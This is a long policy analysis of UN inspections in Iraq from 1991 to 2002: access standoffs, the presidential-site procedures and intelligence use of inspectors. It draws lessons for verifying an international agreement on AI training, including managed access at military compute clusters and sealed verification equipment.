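On 29 October 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave, accusing them of spying. UNSCOM refused to let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality and suspended inspections when Iraq turned the Americans away. While inspectors were absent, Iraq moved dual-use equipment out of view of the monitoring cameras. In January 1998 Iraq stopped another team after one day, complaining that too many of its members were American or British.

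Iraq finally stopped cooperating altogether in 1998. On 5 August it ended disarmament inspections but let UNSCOM keep monitoring known sites, and on 31 October it ended the monitoring too.

### The 1996 rules for sensitive sites

In March 1996 Iraq refused access to several sites that UNSCOM had linked to concealment, and more standoffs followed in June. On 22 June Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, agreed on rules for places that Iraq considered sensitive for its national security. An inspection of such a site went roughly as follows:

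1. The team arrived without notice, and its Iraqi escorts declared the site sensitive.
2. Iraq was supposed to stop all movement at the site while a senior official traveled there.
3. Four inspectors went in to judge whether the site contained anything relevant to their work.
4. The rest of the team entered only if the four found something.

The 1991 letters allowed the whole team to go in at once, but the new rules gave Iraq several ways to gain time. It could declare a site sensitive after the inspectors had arrived, and its official could be slow to appear. Four people also needed much longer than a full team to search a large headquarters. The ban on movement was meant to make the wait harmless, but it depended on Iraqi guards to enforce it, and inspectors could not see inside the building.

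In return, Iraq agreed to a joint work program that gave priority to examining Iraq's concealment methods. The Washington Institute says that the rules were designed to preserve Iraq's sovereignty, but that the United States and other allies saw them as a concession. Ekéus had a reason to compromise because his inspectors could not force their way in. But Iraq held up inspectors again in July. In December 1997, UNSCOM negotiated larger entry teams for large sites.

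### The Council's responses

The dates and votes from 1996 onward come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Response | Did access improve? |
|---|---|---|
| August 1991 | Resolution 707 finds a material breach | No; Iraq blocked UNSCOM's helicopters three weeks later |
| September 1991 | Statements by the Council's president, with a threat of enforcement | Yes; Iraq freed the team in the parking lot and accepted the helicopters |
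| July 1992 | Statement finding a material breach over the Agriculture Ministry | Partly; a different team got in after 23 days |
| January 1993 | Statements finding a breach over UN flights, then American, British and French air strikes | Yes; Iraq let the flights resume |
| 12 June 1996 | Resolution 1060 deplores refusals of access | Partly; Iraq agreed to the rules for sensitive sites |
| 21 June 1997 | Resolution 1115 condemns repeated refusals | No; Iraq blocked another site in September |
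| 23 October 1997 | Resolution 1134 threatens to restrict officials' travel | No; Iraq ordered the Americans out six days later |
| 12 November 1997 | Resolution 1137 imposes the travel restrictions | Not at first; Iraq expelled the Americans the next day but let them return that month after Russian mediation |
| 2 March 1998 | Resolution 1154 endorses the February memorandum on presidential sites and threatens the "severest consequences" | Yes, until August |
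| 9 September 1998 | Resolution 1194 suspends reviews of the sanctions | No; Iraq stopped monitoring as well in October |
| 5 November 1998 | Resolution 1205 condemns the end of cooperation | Briefly; Iraq promised to cooperate when the United States and Britain threatened to attack |
| December 1998 | American and British air strikes, without a new Council decision | No; inspectors stayed out until November 2002 |

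The Council had few penalties left to threaten. It had already imposed a trade embargo in 1990, before inspections began, so it could threaten only war or minor measures such as travel restrictions. Suspending the sanctions reviews in September 1998 was also a weak penalty, because Iraq's leaders no longer expected a review to help them.

Ekéus got more from these threats than their wording suggests. The Conversation credits his timing with getting Iraq to give way before the Council lost patience, and with there being fewer air strikes than were threatened. This approach required Council members to back him when he asked, and their support became harder to get as they disagreed about how the sanctions should end.

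### How the permanent members divided

The political scientist Reid Pauly has studied this dispute using recordings of Saddam's meetings that American-led forces captured in 2003. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he writes that the United States and Britain wanted to keep the sanctions until inspectors had verified complete disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to lift them in stages as Iraq complied.

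Saddam first tried to exploit the split in October 1994, when he moved troops toward Kuwait. He hoped that France, Russia and China would help him trade a withdrawal for relief from sanctions. Instead the Council unanimously demanded that he pull back, and he did.

The division could also encourage disclosure. In May 1995 Aziz told Saddam that France and Russia could not defend Iraq's failure to answer questions about biological weapons. He advised admitting to a past program so that the two countries could argue for sanctions relief. Iraq made the admission on 1 July. A promise of partial relief might have produced more such admissions, but the sanctions rule in resolution 687 did not allow for such a promise.

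By 1997 the split in the Council mainly helped Iraq to resist. China, France and Russia abstained on resolution 1134, along with Egypt and Kenya, and within a week Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. The timing suggests that Iraq saw an opportunity, although it may have planned the order earlier. All fifteen members then voted for the travel restrictions in November, so Iraq was wrong if it expected the Council to stay divided. Russia later negotiated the inspectors' return, which gave Iraq a sympathetic intermediary among the permanent members.

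Council members disagreed more than their votes show. The Council adopted 39 resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait from 1992 to 2002, 32 of them unanimously. Members could agree that Iraq must give inspectors access without agreeing on what to do if it refused. None of the access resolutions of 1996 to 1998 explicitly authorized force. The United States and Britain claimed authority for the December 1998 strikes from earlier resolutions, while Russia and China condemned the strikes.

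### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

UNSCOM thought Iraq was hiding weapons and the means to make them, and it had strong evidence that Iraq had done so in the early 1990s. A report from Al Atheer, a center for nuclear weapons development, described orders from April 1991 to remove evidence, alter the buildings, invent cover stories and rehearse for inspections. Later that year a major in the Special Republican Guard hid missile production equipment at a villa near Baghdad, where it stayed until March 1992. UNSCOM learned this from the major and others involved, not from Iraq's declarations.

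The explanation is weaker for the late 1990s, since searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. Gregory Koblentz, another political scientist who has worked with captured Iraqi records, argues that in those years Saddam was mainly protecting his own security forces. The organizations that had hidden weapons in 1991 also guarded him, so when UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment, its inspectors asked to see his guards' bases, vehicle records and communications. Saddam had reason to worry about this, because in June 1996, the month of the standoffs, his security services broke up a coup plot backed by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

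A truck leaving a Special Republican Guard base during a standoff would fit either explanation, because it might have carried missile parts or the plans for Saddam's protection, and UNSCOM usually could not see which. The Air Force document fits Koblentz's account less well, because a count of bombs dropped in the 1980s would have been of little use to someone planning to kill Saddam.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers an explanation for both periods. Admitting more past cheating would make Iraq look less trustworthy, and the sanctions would probably stay. They would also stay if Iraq kept denying the cheating, because inspectors would not certify that it had disarmed. Iraq's leaders therefore tried to admit only what they believed the inspectors already knew.

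After Hussein Kamel left for Jordan in 1995, Iraq disclosed much more about its past weapons programs. Pauly cites a later CIA review that judged this a genuine attempt to come clean. But according to *The Icarus Trap* in War on the Rocks, the disclosures deepened foreign governments' belief that Iraq had more to hide.

Braut-Hegghammer also blames disorder inside the Iraqi state. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully in August 1995, but many still acted as if they had something to hide. Subordinates who had spent years concealing documents feared that handing them over might anger him, even with his permission.

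Pauly thinks this puts too much of the blame on Iraq. In his view, Saddam would have disclosed more if he had believed that disclosure would end the punishment, and the United States gave him little reason to believe it. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that made removing Saddam official American policy. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

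The recordings are good evidence of what Saddam told his inner circle, but his advisers had strong reasons to agree with him. The dilemma was about admitting past violations, so it cannot excuse new ones, such as Iraq's import of banned missile gyroscopes in 1995.

Some analysts have suggested that Saddam wanted his enemies, especially Iran, to think he still had weapons. According to War on the Rocks, an Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt." Pauly found no new support for this idea in the captured records, and simpler explanations account for most of what Iraq did. In 1991 Iraq had real weapons to hide, and by 1998 it was protecting its leader and saw no reward for further cooperation.

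An AI agreement could create the same trap if it penalized developers for prohibited training runs they admitted in their first declarations. A grace period for honest first declarations would give developers less reason to lie, but it would also let some keep the benefits of breaking the rules.

### Did force work?

The threat of force worked in September 1991. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council was asking it to let a team of inspectors leave a parking lot, which Iraq could do in an hour. The strikes of January 1993 also followed a narrow dispute, over whether UNSCOM could fly its own aircraft into Iraq, and Iraq soon gave way.

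In November 1998 the Council demanded open-ended cooperation. Iraq promised it on 14 November to avert an attack, but UNSCOM reported within a month that Iraq was still obstructing its work. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors on 16 December, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days.

After the bombing, Iraq refused to let the inspectors return. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run its centrifuge program for enriching uranium, thought the bombing had backfired. Aziz said that sanctions had been enough to bear and that having inspectors as well had been too much. The threat of attack was also no longer effective, because Iraq now knew what would happen if it refused inspections and had survived it.

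Supporters of force could answer that compromise had done no better. Before the strikes, the Washington Institute argued that each deal with Iraq held for less time than the last, and that the February 1998 agreement had produced only four months of inspections. The strikes may also have damaged missile factories, which was one of their aims. But they failed to enforce inspections. None took place for almost four years afterward, and Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2 in that time.

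Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this decision, since Saddam had little reason to think cooperation would save him, and adds that Iraq no longer had a weapons program to give up. A large enough threat could get inspectors back into Iraq, but it did not keep them there, because the invasion went ahead.

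In Iran, as in Iraq, bombing left inspectors knowing less about what remained. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, after Israel and the United States had begun attacking nuclear sites there. In July 2026 Iran International reported a UN official's warning that the agency had lost its continuity of knowledge, meaning its unbroken record of Iran's nuclear material and equipment, and that its awareness of the program had declined further after new American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran had not provided the access needed to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Russia and China had voted against adopting the meeting's agenda. Anews reported that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. Iran's case differs from Iraq's because the IAEA had been inspecting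 Iran under a treaty, and the attackers were trying to destroy facilities, not to win access for inspectors.

### What a delay would allow in AI

The four days in the parking lot did little harm to the inspectors' case because the inspectors had the documents. Even when Iraq used a delay to move equipment, it needed trucks, which a reconnaissance plane could photograph. An AI developer could send a model's weights out of the building over a fast network link in under three minutes, less time than inspectors would have spent waiting for the senior official under the 1996 rules.

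A longer delay could let the developer finish training a model. The table applies the lengths of four Iraqi disputes to the example site from earlier sections. That site's 32,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

| Delay in Iraq | Length | Computation at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Parking-lot standoff, 1991 | 4 days | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| First refusal to entry at the Agriculture Ministry, 1992 | 23 days | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
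| End of disarmament inspections to resolution 1194, 1998 | 35 days | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| End of disarmament inspections to the air strikes, 1998 | 133 days | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even the shortest delay would leave time for more than four times the computation at which the MIRI draft bans training. The longest would outlast the whole 90-day run by six weeks. This could happen even if the Council acted at its usual speed. In 1998 it took five weeks to pass a resolution that every member supported.

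An agreement could reduce the reward for stalling by requiring the operator to stop its chips as soon as a dispute over access began. Inspectors could check this from outside the building, because the site's power use would fall sharply from 45 MW. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 32,000 idle chips would cost the operator about $1.5 million a day, giving it a reason to settle quickly. The agreement would need to limit how often inspectors could trigger a shutdown, or they could use it to pressure a company that had done nothing wrong.

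Copying the model takes very little power, so stopping the chips would not prevent it. The operator would also have to cut the site's outside network links. An operator could ignore both requirements. Inspectors would then know within minutes that something was wrong, but would still have to wait for governments to act. If governments later bombed the site, they could destroy the chips but not a copy of the model that the operator had already sent elsewhere.

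## How were the presidential sites inspected, and what would secret AI facilities require?

Iraq opened eight presidential sites to UN inspectors in 1998, but only under special procedures that the UN Secretary-General negotiated while the United States was threatening to bomb. The inspectors visited about 1,000 buildings and found most of them empty. Governments would probably want similar procedures for military AI clusters, and developers would probably want them for the buildings where they keep model weights. An inspector could carry the weights away on a single drive, so an AI inspectorate would have to accept tighter limits on its staff than Iraq obtained.

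### Iraq's list of closed sites

In December 1997 Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus as UNSCOM's chairman, went to Baghdad to ask for access to every site in Iraq. Aziz answered by sorting the sites into five categories, which Butler described in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997).

| Category | Examples | Access Iraq offered |
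|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, military camps and warehouses | Unrestricted |
| National security | Republican Guard and intelligence sites | Under the 1996 rules for sensitive sites, but never to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and sovereign | Places where Saddam lived or worked, headquarters of ministries | None, not even from the air |
| Civilian | Private homes | Only if the owner agreed |
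| Foreign | Embassies, foreign companies | UNSCOM had to ask the owners itself |

Butler offered special arrangements for the presidential sites, and Aziz replied that none could satisfy Iraq. He also refused to supply a map of the sites, saying it would help the United States bomb them.

In January Aziz named eight presidential sites, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Butler suggested special procedures for the buildings where Saddam lived and worked, and the ordinary sensitive-site rules for the warehouses and other buildings around them. Aziz asked him instead to postpone all inspections of these sites until April. He wondered whether UNSCOM really believed that Iraq would hide anthrax or VX in the president's residences, and whether Iraq would have left them there if it had.

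In his second point, Aziz predicted fairly accurately what a single visit would find, but that was a poor reason to close the sites to inspectors permanently, because Iraq could have moved weapons into them once it knew nobody would look.

In February Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, sent a small team to survey the eight sites. The team's report, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, gives the sites' total area as 31.5 square kilometers, about a third of it artificial lakes. The surveyors saw mostly guesthouses and villas, with government offices only at the Republican Palace in Baghdad. Annan then flew to Baghdad, met Saddam, and signed a memorandum of understanding with Aziz on 23 February.

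### The memorandum and resolution 1154

Iraq promised in the memorandum to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity." UNSCOM's existing procedures applied everywhere outside the eight presidential sites, so Iraq gave up its claim that ministry headquarters were closed to inspectors.

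Inside the eight sites, the inspectors would work as part of a Special Group that also included senior diplomats. Annan issued detailed procedures on 9 March:

1. The head of UNSCOM or the IAEA decides that a visit is necessary, sets the date and time, and picks the team's leader.
2. A commissioner appointed by Annan assigns at least two diplomats to the team.
3. The commissioner notifies Iraq, at a moment that UNSCOM or the IAEA chooses, and says how many people are coming.
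4. The team enters with the same rights as at any other site. It must behave in a way that suits the place and listen to Iraqi objections to entering a particular building, but it makes the decision itself.
5. The diplomats watch and report to the commissioner, who can take problems to Annan.
6. The commissioner writes a report, which UNSCOM's chairman sends to the Council through Annan.

UNSCOM therefore still chose what to inspect and when. The procedures set no minimum notice, so surprise visits remained possible in theory. The main change was that Iraq could now complain to someone other than the chief inspector. Annan appointed Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat and the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament, as commissioner.

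The Council endorsed the memorandum in resolution 1154 on 2 March and threatened Iraq with unspecified "severest consequences" for any violation. Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, said the sponsors, Britain and Japan, had assured other members that they did not intend to authorize force automatically, according to the United Nations' *Acting Under Chapter VII, Security Council Endorses Memorandum of Understanding* (1998). Inter Press Service reported that the United States secured the vote only after accepting wording that kept the matter under the Council's control.

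The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, still called the vote a victory. Democracy Now!'s *UN Security Council Warns Iraq of Severest Consequences* reports that the United States maintained that earlier resolutions already authorized it to attack. All fifteen members could vote for the text because it did not settle that disagreement.

### The visits of March and April 1998

The Special Group visited all eight sites between 26 March and 2 April, with 20 diplomats and about 71 inspectors. Charles Duelfer, Butler's American deputy, led the inspectors. His report and Dhanapala's appear in Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998).

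The visits were meant to produce a baseline survey of where the buildings were and what they were for. An UNSCOM official told the Arms Control Association that the visits also let inspectors judge whether anyone could use the sites to make or store weapons. The inspectors had little time for more. If three teams each worked ten hours a day for seven days, they had about 13 minutes per building, including the walk to the next one.

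The inspectors found no prohibited material and very little else. Outside Baghdad, the sites contained no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared the buildings because it expected air strikes. That was plausible that spring, but Iraq had also had more than a month's warning of the inspection. During the visits, Duelfer told the Associated Press that he did not expect to find weapons and that the aim was to establish the right of access, as the Minnesota Daily reported.

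Dhanapala's account is mostly favorable. He described relations between the two sides as professional and noted that the Iraqis were often willing to break down doors, even steel ones, when nobody could find the key.

Duelfer was more worried about the precedents:

- **Appeals over his head.** Iraq at first refused to let UNSCOM photograph the sites from a helicopter. It would not discuss the matter with Duelfer and went to Annan's representatives and then to Annan, who backed UNSCOM. Duelfer warned that without such backing, chief inspectors could lose their authority in later disputes.
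- **Diplomats who took sides.** A few of the diplomats argued Iraq's case against the inspectors on the spot.
- **A diplomat for every building.** Iraq insisted on this, although the procedures did not require it. Duelfer agreed for this mission only. A surprise visit needs several small teams moving quickly, and flying in enough diplomats to accompany them would give the visit away.
- **Crowds.** Iraqi escorts often outnumbered inspectors by five to one inside the buildings, and the convoys were sometimes more than a kilometer long.

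The two sides also disagreed about whether the inspectors could come back. Duelfer wanted a clause requiring Iraq to give 24 hours' notice before changing a site's boundaries. Iraq's oil minister, Amer Rashid, had the clause removed because it implied a continuing right of access. The memorandum covered "initial and subsequent entries," which Iraq took to mean a limited series of visits. Duelfer told the Council that the problem had only been postponed.

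### Did the deal help?

Annan told the Council that the agreement had averted a grave threat to peace and strengthened the authority of UNSCOM's chairman. Inter Press Service reported that Butler also welcomed it, partly because Saddam had been directly involved. The first results supported them. In March, an UNSCOM team that Iraq had blocked in January returned and entered every site it had chosen, including the Defense Ministry. UNSCOM later reported that by 6 May Butler considered access good enough to end the travel restrictions on Iraqi officials.

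Much of the case against the deal comes from Butler's April 1998 report, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998). He wrote that UNSCOM had made virtually no progress in verifying disarmament because of the crisis, and that arguments about procedure had displaced work on the weapons. He added that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded.

The memorandum also gave some sites special treatment. Resolution 687 did not distinguish palaces from factories, but Iraq obtained that distinction by refusing access until the Secretary-General came to negotiate. The special treatment outlasted UNSCOM, because the Council applied the same procedures to UNMOVIC in 1999.

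The deal gave inspectors more access than Iraq had offered in December, when it had not mapped the closed sites and counted every ministry's headquarters among them. The deal also delayed the bombing by almost ten months. But the visits tested only whether inspectors could enter by appointment. When Iraq ended disarmament inspections four months later, the two sides still had not agreed on whether inspectors could return to the palaces.

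### The visit of December 2002

Resolution 1441 abolished the special procedures for presidential sites, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA soon inspected one, Sijood, without diplomats. On 3 December 2002, 18 UNMOVIC and five IAEA inspectors left their Baghdad headquarters at about 8:30 a.m. and reached the site's front and rear gates at 8:55, according to the United Nations' *Daily report on the activities of the UNMOVIC and IAEA inspection teams* (2002). They were inside within minutes. Nobody could leave during the inspection, but senior Iraqi officials could enter, according to UN News' *UN weapons inspectors visit presidential site in Iraq*.

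The search lasted an hour and a half and apparently found nothing, VOA reported. An Iraqi general, Hossam Mohammed Amin, called it unjustified. Iraq dismissed it as a "show" because the inspectors had brought no gas masks or detection gear, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inspecting Iraq*. But Perricos, who led the UNMOVIC team, said they were looking for documents, as the IAEA recorded, and a document search doesn't require that equipment.

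The visit shows that inspectors could enter a palace without a month of preparation or a diplomatic escort. But it took place under the threat of invasion, and few states would accept such a visit to their most secret buildings.

### AI facilities that would claim an exemption

Armed forces would be the first to ask for special treatment. A military cluster might analyze satellite images or simulate weapons, and its owner would not want foreigners to learn which. The owner would also repeat Aziz's objection to a map, since a plan of the site's power lines and cooling plant would help an enemy attack it. But a full exemption for military clusters would leave a large gap in any limit on training. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban, in nine days.

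Intelligence contractors' secret work would be harder to separate from their ordinary business. Amazon, for example, has sold classified cloud computing to American intelligence agencies for more than a decade. A company that does both kinds of work could claim that one secret room makes a whole campus sensitive. Duelfer's team had to correct the boundaries of four of the eight presidential sites, even though all of them had walls or fences. The boundary of a secret cluster would also have to follow its network cables, because chips outside a closed room can work on the same problem as chips inside it.

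Private AI laboratories would want protection for their model weights and training methods, and their governments might support them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, though it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

In 1998 the Council limited the privilege to eight named sites. Limiting the number of sites would do little to restrict secret AI work, because a single site can hold 32,000 chips or more. An agreement would need to cap the share of a country's chips that special sites could hold. Even with a 5% cap, a country with a million chips could keep 50,000 at these sites. If nobody checked them, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

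### What an inspector could take

A visitor who sees a missile factory learns what the owner can make, but still needs machines, materials and skilled workers to make the same missiles. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without paying for training, which cost roughly $140 million in the earlier example. A thief could run a stolen trillion-weight model on about 32 chips, which fit in four servers.

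The owner might never notice that a model had been stolen. The thief could pass the copy on or retrain it to remove its safeguards, so an inspectorate set up to control dangerous models could end up spreading one.

Training methods are less valuable than finished weights but much easier to steal. A trick that cuts the cost of training by two-thirds might fit into a paragraph, which an inspector could memorize and carry past guards who search for drives. A hidden channel of one kilobit per second, far too slow for stealing weights, could send a thousand characters of text in eight seconds.

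An inspector could also leak classified data, customers' files or the site's layout, or plant software that damages the model. UNSCOM's experts were immune from arrest under the 1991 letters. An AI agreement would have to specify who could prosecute an inspector for theft and whether the inspectorate would waive immunity. It might also provide for compensation, though this would not recover stolen weights.

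### Managed access at a military cluster

Suppose an army declares 3,200 H100 chips in 400 servers, all in one hall on a large base. It says the chips only run trained models on classified images. Inspectors want to know whether the chips match the declaration and whether anyone has used them for a prohibited training run. The army does not want the inspectors to learn anything else.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves unchecked |
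|---|---|---|
| Escorted route from the gate to the hall | Aircraft, weapons and other work on the base | Chips in buildings off the route |
| Switched-off screens and covered racks | Code, messages and images on display | What the software is doing |
| Sealed equipment that shows only agreed results | Weights, classified data and training methods | Anything the parties did not agree to test |
| Joint custody of the equipment and records | Weights against theft by inspectors, and records against secret changes by the army | Copies and deletions made before the records were locked up |
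| Search of inspectors as they leave | Drives, recordings and notes | What inspectors remember |

The team would arrive without notice at every gate, as UNMOVIC did at Sijood. The army would stop people from leaving and disconnect the hall from outside networks. The army might object that soldiers depend on the system from minute to minute, so the agreement could require it to run such work on a small separate cluster.

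Inside the hall, the army would cover everything on the racks except the serial numbers. Inspectors would then choose servers from a numbered list, and army technicians would open them. If 20 of the 400 servers held faster chips than the army had declared, a random sample of 50 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. To look for chips elsewhere on the base, inspectors could measure its power supply or ask to see a few other randomly chosen rooms.

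### Sealed equipment and its custody

To check for training, inspectors would need equipment that handles secret data without revealing it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the same problem from 1996 to 2002, when they developed ways to check plutonium from warheads without exposing classified details of the design. Their equipment measured the material behind an "information barrier" and showed only whether it passed. For AI, a sealed computer would re-run samples of the army's recorded work and display "match," "no match" or "test failed."

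Even such short answers can reveal secrets if inspectors may ask whatever they like. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possibilities, so inspectors who asked ten times whether a model was larger than some size, changing the size each time, could narrow the range about a thousandfold. The two sides would have to fix the questions in the agreement and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

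The army would also suspect that the computer hid a recorder, and the inspectors would suspect that it was rigged to show "match" every time. The two sides could build ten identical units and let the inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine apart. If the army had rigged one unit, there would be a 10% chance that the inspectors used it and a 90% chance that they took it apart. If it had rigged all ten in the same way, the inspectors would have nine chances to notice. This works only if taking a unit apart reveals the tampering. Cankaya's doubts about advanced chips, described earlier, apply here, because a sabotaged chip can look normal even when opened.

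The unit would never leave the base after use, since its memory might still hold secrets. It and the army's records would stay in a room with two locks, and each side would hold one key. The army could still break in, because the room would be on its own soil. Inspectors would see the damage but might lose the evidence, as UNSCOM did when Iraq seized the Air Force document in 1998. Hashes of the records, stored abroad, would at least stop the army from passing off false ones as the originals.

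A "no match" result would need an agreed response, because the army would probably blame a fault. The inspectors could repeat the test on another unit. If that unit didn't match either, a few experts approved by both sides could read the disputed record in the locked room, without taking anything out. Neutral observers might help settle arguments at this stage. The 1998 visits suggest that they should live near the site, so that inspectors don't have to wait for them, and have no say over which doors the team opens.

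Sealed equipment works only for questions that both sides thought of beforehand. Inspectors in Iraq learned a lot from things nobody had listed, such as the labels on packages of growth media and the air defenses around a supposed animal feed plant. Inspectors at a site with covered racks and a three-word display would be unlikely to notice such things. The agreement could therefore let them see more when they had evidence from outside the site, such as a supplier's records or an employee's testimony. The army would have to accept that such evidence could lead to inspectors seeing some of its secrets.

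## Were the inspectors independent of the governments that supported them?

UNSCOM was never fully independent, because it borrowed most of its staff, equipment and intelligence from a few governments, above all the United States. American agencies kept some of what they collected through UNSCOM for their own use. UNMOVIC hired its own staff and refused to pass information back to governments, but it lost experienced inspectors and probably some intelligence. An AI inspectorate would have more trouble finding independent staff, because most people who have trained the largest models work for a few companies in the United States and China.

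### Borrowed experts and aircraft

The Security Council gave UNSCOM a mandate in 1991 but no approved budget. That October, Ekeus reported that he had no guaranteed funds and could offer only short-term posts. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, he spent much of his time asking governments for money.

UNSCOM therefore relied on governments for what it could not afford. They lent it experts and supplied satellite images along with their own interpretation of them, and the United States provided the U-2 free of charge. A member state also supplied the encryption for UNSCOM's messages. It was meant to keep Iraq from reading them, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that some other countries could have broken it.

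Hatt, a British defense official, served as an UNSCOM commissioner for about three years. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), he writes that UNSCOM usually had the money it needed for its main tasks but often feared bankruptcy, which probably limited some inspections.

UNSCOM's finances improved in 1996, when Iraq accepted a UN program that let it sell oil, with the proceeds going into a UN account. UNSCOM received 0.8% of the revenue and could now pay for aircraft that governments had been lending it. But its income depended on Iraq's oil exports, and most of its experts were still on loan.

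In an interview for Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, Butler said UNSCOM would ask a range of governments for a biologist or two chemists, then choose from the people they offered. Many came from defense or intelligence agencies, because that was where weapons experts worked. They signed an agreement not to give information to unauthorized people, but Butler assumed that experts of every nationality briefed their governments when they got home.

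### UNSCOM's own eavesdropping

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq managed to move material before inspectors reached it. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, suggested listening to the radio messages of the Iraqi units responsible. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. A Washington Post report of 8 January 1999, which appears in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes how it worked:

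1. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq and recorded coded messages between Iraqi security organizations.
2. UNSCOM had the recordings delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States.
3. Analysts there decoded and translated them.
4. UNSCOM used the results to study how Iraq hid material.

The messages included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide prohibited items. Decoding them took too long to affect the inspection in progress, but it helped UNSCOM understand Iraq's methods.

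These organizations also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who decoded the recordings could learn about his security as well as about hidden weapons. Ekeus said he had warned Council members about this in early 1997. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ritter said his team would "dump" anything about Saddam's personal safety. But his team could not control what analysts in other countries kept.

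UNSCOM also had trouble getting the results. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the CIA director that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions and received the data from none of them, as Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic receivers that sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The United States allowed only Butler and his deputy, Duelfer, to see the results. American officials said the change protected inspectors from being caught with scanners. Ritter said the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain control of the information. UNSCOM could no longer tell whether it was getting everything relevant, and its officials became so suspicious that the United States let them examine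 raw material at the agency's headquarters.

### The press reports of 1999

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping to penetrate Saddam's security forces. American officials that day called the information a byproduct of inspections and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). The next day officials confirmed that the United States had intercepted messages and kept some of the information for itself, but argued that this was a bonus from work UNSCOM had requested.

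Asked whether UNSCOM had facilitated spying, Butler said "Absolutely not!", as quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S., UN Deny New Spying Charges* (1999). He said he had accepted help only for disarmament and denied handing control of an UNSCOM operation to the Americans. Annan's advisers had told Gellman that the Secretary-General was convinced the United States had misused UNSCOM. Annan's spokesman replied that the Secretary-General had "only rumours," according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

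In March, Gellman (1999) reported a separate American operation that was harder to defend. UNSCOM had started sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio through relay stations in 1996. Gellman's anonymous sources said that the American technicians who built the relays worked for intelligence agencies and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with prohibited weapons. The sources said the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation, but not Ekeus or Butler.

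Ekeus did not believe the report. He said Iraqi technicians constantly took the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the report. Butler later told Frontline that he could not know whether others had used UNSCOM without telling him, but that doing so would have been wrong.

Ritter went further in a book published that year, writing that the CIA had placed officers on inspection teams from 1992, according to *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999). In a later essay on ZNetwork, he says that the CIA planned the September 1991 search that led to the parking-lot standoff, and that it used members of an inspection team in the failed coup of June 1996 without UNSCOM's knowledge.

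He also writes that in 1997 he distracted Iraqi officials during an inspection so that a British intelligence officer could try to recruit one of them, and that Butler had approved the plan. If this is true, UNSCOM's leaders sometimes knew that a government was using an inspection to recruit spies, though the British had promised to share any useful information with UNSCOM.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
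|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM recorded Iraqi security forces' messages from 1996 | Ekeus, Ritter and US officials agree | Established |
| The United States took over in 1998 and kept some information | US officials confirmed it | Established, but Ritter and US officials disagree about whether UNSCOM got everything relevant |
| Some inspectors came from intelligence agencies | Butler and US officials acknowledged it | Established, but US officials denied that Americans reported to Washington separately |
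| American technicians hid antennas in the camera relays | Gellman cites documents and anonymous officials | Disputed by Ekeus |
| The CIA used an inspection team in the 1996 coup attempt | Ritter's account | Unconfirmed |
| The United States used UNSCOM's information to choose bombing targets in December 1998 | Ritter's claim, and strikes on organizations UNSCOM had investigated | Unproven, and Butler doubted it |

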